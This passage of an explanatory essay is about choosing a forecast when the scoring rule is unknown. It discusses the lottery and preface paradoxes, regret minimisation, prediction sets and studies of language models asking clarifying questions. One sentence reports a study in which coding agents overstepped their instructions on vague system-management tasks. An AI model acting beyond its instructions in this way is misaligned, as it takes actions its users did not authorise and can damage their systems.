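This kind of inference needs many past forecasts and their outcomes. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) also estimates the reported quantity from a series of forecasts. Even a long record may not be enough to identify that quantity, because the mean, median and mode are the same in a symmetric distribution with one peak. Some forecasters also don't rationally report any of the three. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that no average of the mean, median and mode could explain the forecasts of younger people with below-median incomes.

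### Twenty claims at 95% each

A structured answer also leaves open whether the forecaster vouches for each part or for the whole. Suppose a researcher writes a report with 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the expected number of false claims is one. So it isn't obvious that the researcher can assert all 20.

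In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described a similar case, now known as the preface paradox. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, makes the conflict sharper. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. The argument has three premises:

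1. It is rational to accept a claim if its probability is high enough, such as above 99%.
2. If it is rational to accept each of several claims, it is rational to accept them all together.
3. It is never rational to accept a contradiction.

At least one premise has to go. Raising the threshold in the first premise doesn't help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction.

The example of the three runners who formed a cycle has the same structure as a lottery with three tickets. Exactly one of the claims "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" is false in each possible order, so each has probability 2/3. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability above 60% will accept all three, even though one must be false. The researcher's 20 claims could also have this structure if they weren't independent. If exactly one were always false, each could still have a 95% chance of being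 true, but the chance that all 20 were true would be zero.

Kyburg gave up the second premise. Small risks add up, so someone can accept each claim without accepting all of them together. The drawback is that a valid argument from 20 accepted premises may lead to a conclusion that nobody should accept.

Other philosophers give up the first premise. Some hold that accepting that a ticket will lose always requires evidence besides good odds, such as the published result. This works well for the lottery but less well for the preface, because the author has other evidence for each statement. A more radical reply is to stop accepting claims altogether and hold only probabilities. That avoids the contradiction, but a forecaster still needs a way to choose what to write when the form allows only one definite answer.

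Decision theory avoids the problem by treating the answer as an estimate. Someone who gives a best estimate claims only that no other permitted answer has a lower expected loss. They don't vouch for every part of the answer, as they would if they asserted it, so the parts don't each need a high probability. In the tournament between A, B, C and D, the mode is the best estimate under exact-match loss, but it includes an upset win for D. A forecaster who asserted that win would be asserting something they think is probably false.

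An estimate doesn't need to satisfy the second premise, because the forecaster needn't believe that the whole estimate is true. The 20 claims can be the estimate with the fewest expected errors even though at least one of them is probably false. The rules of the task may still require consistency, as they do for a ranking.

Readers need to know whether a stated probability applies to each claim or to the whole answer. If each of the 20 claims has a 95% chance of being true, someone whose plan depends on five of them has only a 77% chance that all five are true. For all 20 to be true with probability 95%, each would need a probability of about 99.7%.

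### Asking how the answer will be used

The most direct way to learn the loss is to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard rule from decision theory to language models. The value of a question q is

Σ P(r) V(r) − V, summed over every possible reply r,

where P(r) is the probability of reply r, V(r) is the expected score of the best answer after that reply, and V is the expected score of the best answer without asking. The model should ask only if this value is greater than the cost to the user.

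In the tournament where Y is a slight favourite to beat X in a semi-final but X is the most likely champion, an entrant might think the final is equally likely to count once or twice. If the entrant doesn't ask which rule applies, the best entry has X winning both games and averages 1.0575 points. Asking lets the entrant choose the best entry for the actual rule, which raises the average to 1.065. Asking therefore adds only 0.0075 points on average, even though the reply could change the entry.

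Questions can be worth much more when the request is ambiguous. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) test assistants on working out which item a shopper means. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and each question deducts 0.1. If the shopper is equally likely to mean either of two jackets, guessing scores zero on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one and then answering scores 0.9. If only one jacket is possible, asking a question only lowers the score by 0.1. They trained a small component to choose between a question and an answer that a language model had already written. It chose the optimal number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement learning methods.

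Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers supplied both the value of a right answer and the penalty for asking a question. When nobody has specified the loss, a model has to guess these numbers before it can decide whether to ask.

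Without special training or instructions, models have tended not to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when the models simply had to answer, they asked for clarification on at most about 5% of them. The models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so asking for clarification whenever they suspected ambiguity would have produced many needless requests.

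Training can change this. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague requests. Across both vague and clear requests, it correctly judged whether clarification was needed 84% of the time. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed widely in the accuracy of this judgment, so asking often doesn't ensure that an agent can tell when a question is needed.

Newer models can ask useful questions when instructed to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models question a simulated client about incomplete software requests, then build the software without further help. The 100 tasks came from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. GPT-6 Astra later scored 87.5% on explaining the client's requirements, and its software passed every test on 67 tasks. The two scores had a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models. Better understanding probably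 helps, but stronger models would also tend to do better on both measures.

Asking the user how errors count takes their time and delays the answer. It fails when nobody is available to reply or when the user doesn't yet know how they will use the answer. It also can't produce one right answer for a published forecast whose readers have different losses.

### Inferring the loss from the request

Requests often contain clues about the loss, and using them takes none of the user's time. Someone who asks for an office pool bracket probably wants points, and a doctor who asks which dangerous conditions to rule out probably cares more about missed diagnoses than false alarms.

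Models don't always adapt well even when they know the penalties. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) let models answer directly, answer several interpretations or ask a question. The score was accuracy from 0 to 100, minus a stated penalty for each question and for each word of the answer. The table shows how often three models asked for clarification as the penalty for a question rose.

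| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained for the task | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked fewer, but it cut back less than the much smaller model that the researchers had trained. The trained model also adapted to penalties that it hadn't seen in training.

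Clues about how much damage a mistake could do also had only a weak effect on whether coding agents overstepped their instructions in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). The paper tested five agent configurations on vague instructions for managing computer systems, with tasks based on real incidents. More recent models may do better, since GPT-5.6 Terra followed explicit decision thresholds fairly closely in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, although inferring a threshold from clues is harder.

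This policy fails when the same request fits several losses. "Fill in my bracket" could come from someone whose pool counts every game equally or from someone whose pool doubles the points each round. A wrong guess about the scoring rule is also hard to notice, because the finished bracket doesn't show which rule it was meant for.

### Declaring a default

When a request doesn't say how errors count, a forecaster can state the goal they assumed, such as "These picks aim for the most correct winners, with every game counting equally." The Bank of England does something similar when it publishes the mean, median and mode of its growth and inflation forecasts as separate numbers. In the earlier parcel example, someone who reads "average arrival time, 1:12 pm" has some warning that the courier may not come at that time.

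One possible default is to score an answer by its number of correct parts, since finding the best answer then requires only marginal probabilities and the rules of the task. But readers may expect the mode, the single most probable answer. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Kröger and Pierrot in which the mode was the most common choice when people summarised their beliefs in one number. That is weak evidence about tournament brackets, because people can't easily pick out the most probable of nine quintillion outcomes.

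No default suits every task. Scoring answers by the number of correct parts can favor an empty list, which is useless to someone who needs at least one name. A note stating the assumed scoring rule takes only a sentence, but it doesn't help a reader who ignores it or can't adjust the answer. For example, someone given a tournament bracket for a pool with extra points for the final can see from the note that the bracket was built for another rule, but may not know which picks to change.

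### Limiting the worst regret

If the answer can't include a note, the forecaster can look for an answer that does reasonably well under every plausible loss. An answer's regret under a given scoring rule is the best possible expected score minus the answer's own expected score. The table applies regret to the tournament between X, Y and Z, using each entry's expected points when the final counts once and when it counts twice.

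| Semi-final pick | Title pick | Regret if the final counts once | Regret if the final counts twice | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.87 − 0.855 = 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Y | Z | 0 | 1.26 − 1.19 = 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Y | Y | 0.87 − 0.825 = 0.045 | 1.26 − 1.10 = 0.16 | 0.16 |
| X | Z | 0.87 − 0.77 = 0.10 | 1.26 − 1.09 = 0.17 | 0.17 |

The entry with X winning both games has the smallest worst-case regret. It falls at most 0.015 points short of the best entry under any of the scoring rules, while the entry with Y winning the semi-final and Z the title could fall 0.07 short. Choosing by worst-case regret doesn't require the forecaster to know how likely each scoring rule is.

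The calculation needs a common scale, because a point in one pool may be worth more than a point in another, and the loss from a missed diagnosis isn't measured in points. In this example the scale hardly matters, because the choice would change only if a point were worth more than 4.7 times as much when the final counts once.

The list of plausible losses matters more. Suppose the forecaster adds a rule that almost no pool uses, under which the semi-final counts twice and the final once. The entry with Y and then Z now averages 1.42 points, and the entry with X twice averages 1.305. This raises the worst regret of the entry with X twice from 0.015 to 0.115, so the forecaster should switch to Y and then Z.

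A forecaster who can put even rough probabilities on the scoring rules should use them. With only the original two rules, Y and then Z has the higher average score only if the chance that the final counts once is above 82%. Minimising the worst regret makes more sense when the forecaster has no idea which rule is likelier but can draw up a sensible list of rules. It scores somewhat lower under some of the rules, and it fails when the list is wrong or when every answer does very badly under at least one of them.

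### Giving several answers

The forecaster could also give one answer for each plausible loss function, such as Y for the semi-final and Z for the title if every game counts equally, and X for both if the final counts double. These answers are alternatives and the user needs only one, unlike several entries competing for one prize.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to give several answers to an ambiguous question, each paired with the interpretation behind it. For example, in "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model found every valid answer for 74.1% of ambiguous requests for database queries, compared with 58.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.3% for the best model that relied on prompting alone.

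The drawback is that the model gives unnecessary alternatives. On clear questions about a passage of text, only 40.7% of its answers were correct, compared with 70.6% for a version fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety matters, extra interpretations are better than a wrong guess made without telling the user. That seems right if the user can quickly recognise the interpretation they meant.

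A set of answers can also express uncertainty about the facts. In an experiment by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI system ranked the possible moves and limited players to those it ranked highest. At the system's best setting, players did about 30% better than people without help and more than 2% better than the AI system alone. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites earlier evidence that sets of possible answers can make people more accurate. The wildfire result depends on choosing the right set size, though, and players couldn't pick a move outside the set, whereas most people who receive advice are free to ignore it.

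How large a set should be depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of user, an expert who verifies the options and someone who guesses at random among them. Suppose a set of five labels has a 95% chance of containing the right one, and a set of two has an 80% chance. An expert who always recognises the right label when it is in the set will be right 95% of the time with the larger set and 80% with the smaller. The guesser will be right 19% of the time with the larger set and 40% with the smaller.

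People use prediction sets in several ways. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which some people labelling images chose an answer first and then checked whether the set included it, while others considered only the labels in the set. Clinicians in another study talked about using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

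Hullman and colleagues point out that a set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. A cautious user can choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the set, but may then treat every patient for a deadly disease that is barely possible. The usual guarantee also holds only on average, so sets that contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time overall may do so much less often for some groups of patients.

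Sets of complete structured answers can become too large to use. In the tournament between A, B, C and D, a set with a 95% chance of containing the outcome must include all three possible outcomes. For 64 teams, such a set would usually need far more brackets than anyone could read.

### Attaching marginal probabilities

Readers can apply their own loss function if the answer comes with the marginal probabilities. In the tournament between X, Y and Z, the forecaster could pick X to win both games and also report each team's chances of winning the semi-final and the title. Anyone who knows how many points each round is worth can then find the best consistent entry for their own pool.

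Hullman and colleagues explain that calibrated probabilities are easier to use than sets because someone with no other information can choose the action with the lowest expected loss, whatever the loss function is. But many people who ask for advice know something the model doesn't. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and gives a 30% chance of disease, while the doctor has also heard about a symptom that raises the chance to 60%. Even if the 30% is perfectly calibrated for patients with similar records, a doctor who uses it instead of their own estimate may make a worse decision.

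This is one argument for giving experts a set, because a set leaves the final choice to someone who may know more. The argument isn't decisive, since a doctor who understands what the 30% is based on can adjust it, and a set can also mislead if it leaves out the right diagnosis.

Marginal probabilities are also not enough when the loss depends on which parts are right together, as in the earlier coin-toss example. For the researcher's 20 claims, adding that there is about a 36% chance all are true would help someone who needs the whole list to be right. A program with a more complicated loss could use a sample of complete outcomes.

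The other drawback is that a full set of marginal probabilities is large. For a 64-team tournament it has 384 numbers, one for each team in each round. Few people could turn them into the best bracket without a program, and the pool's entry form has no space for them.
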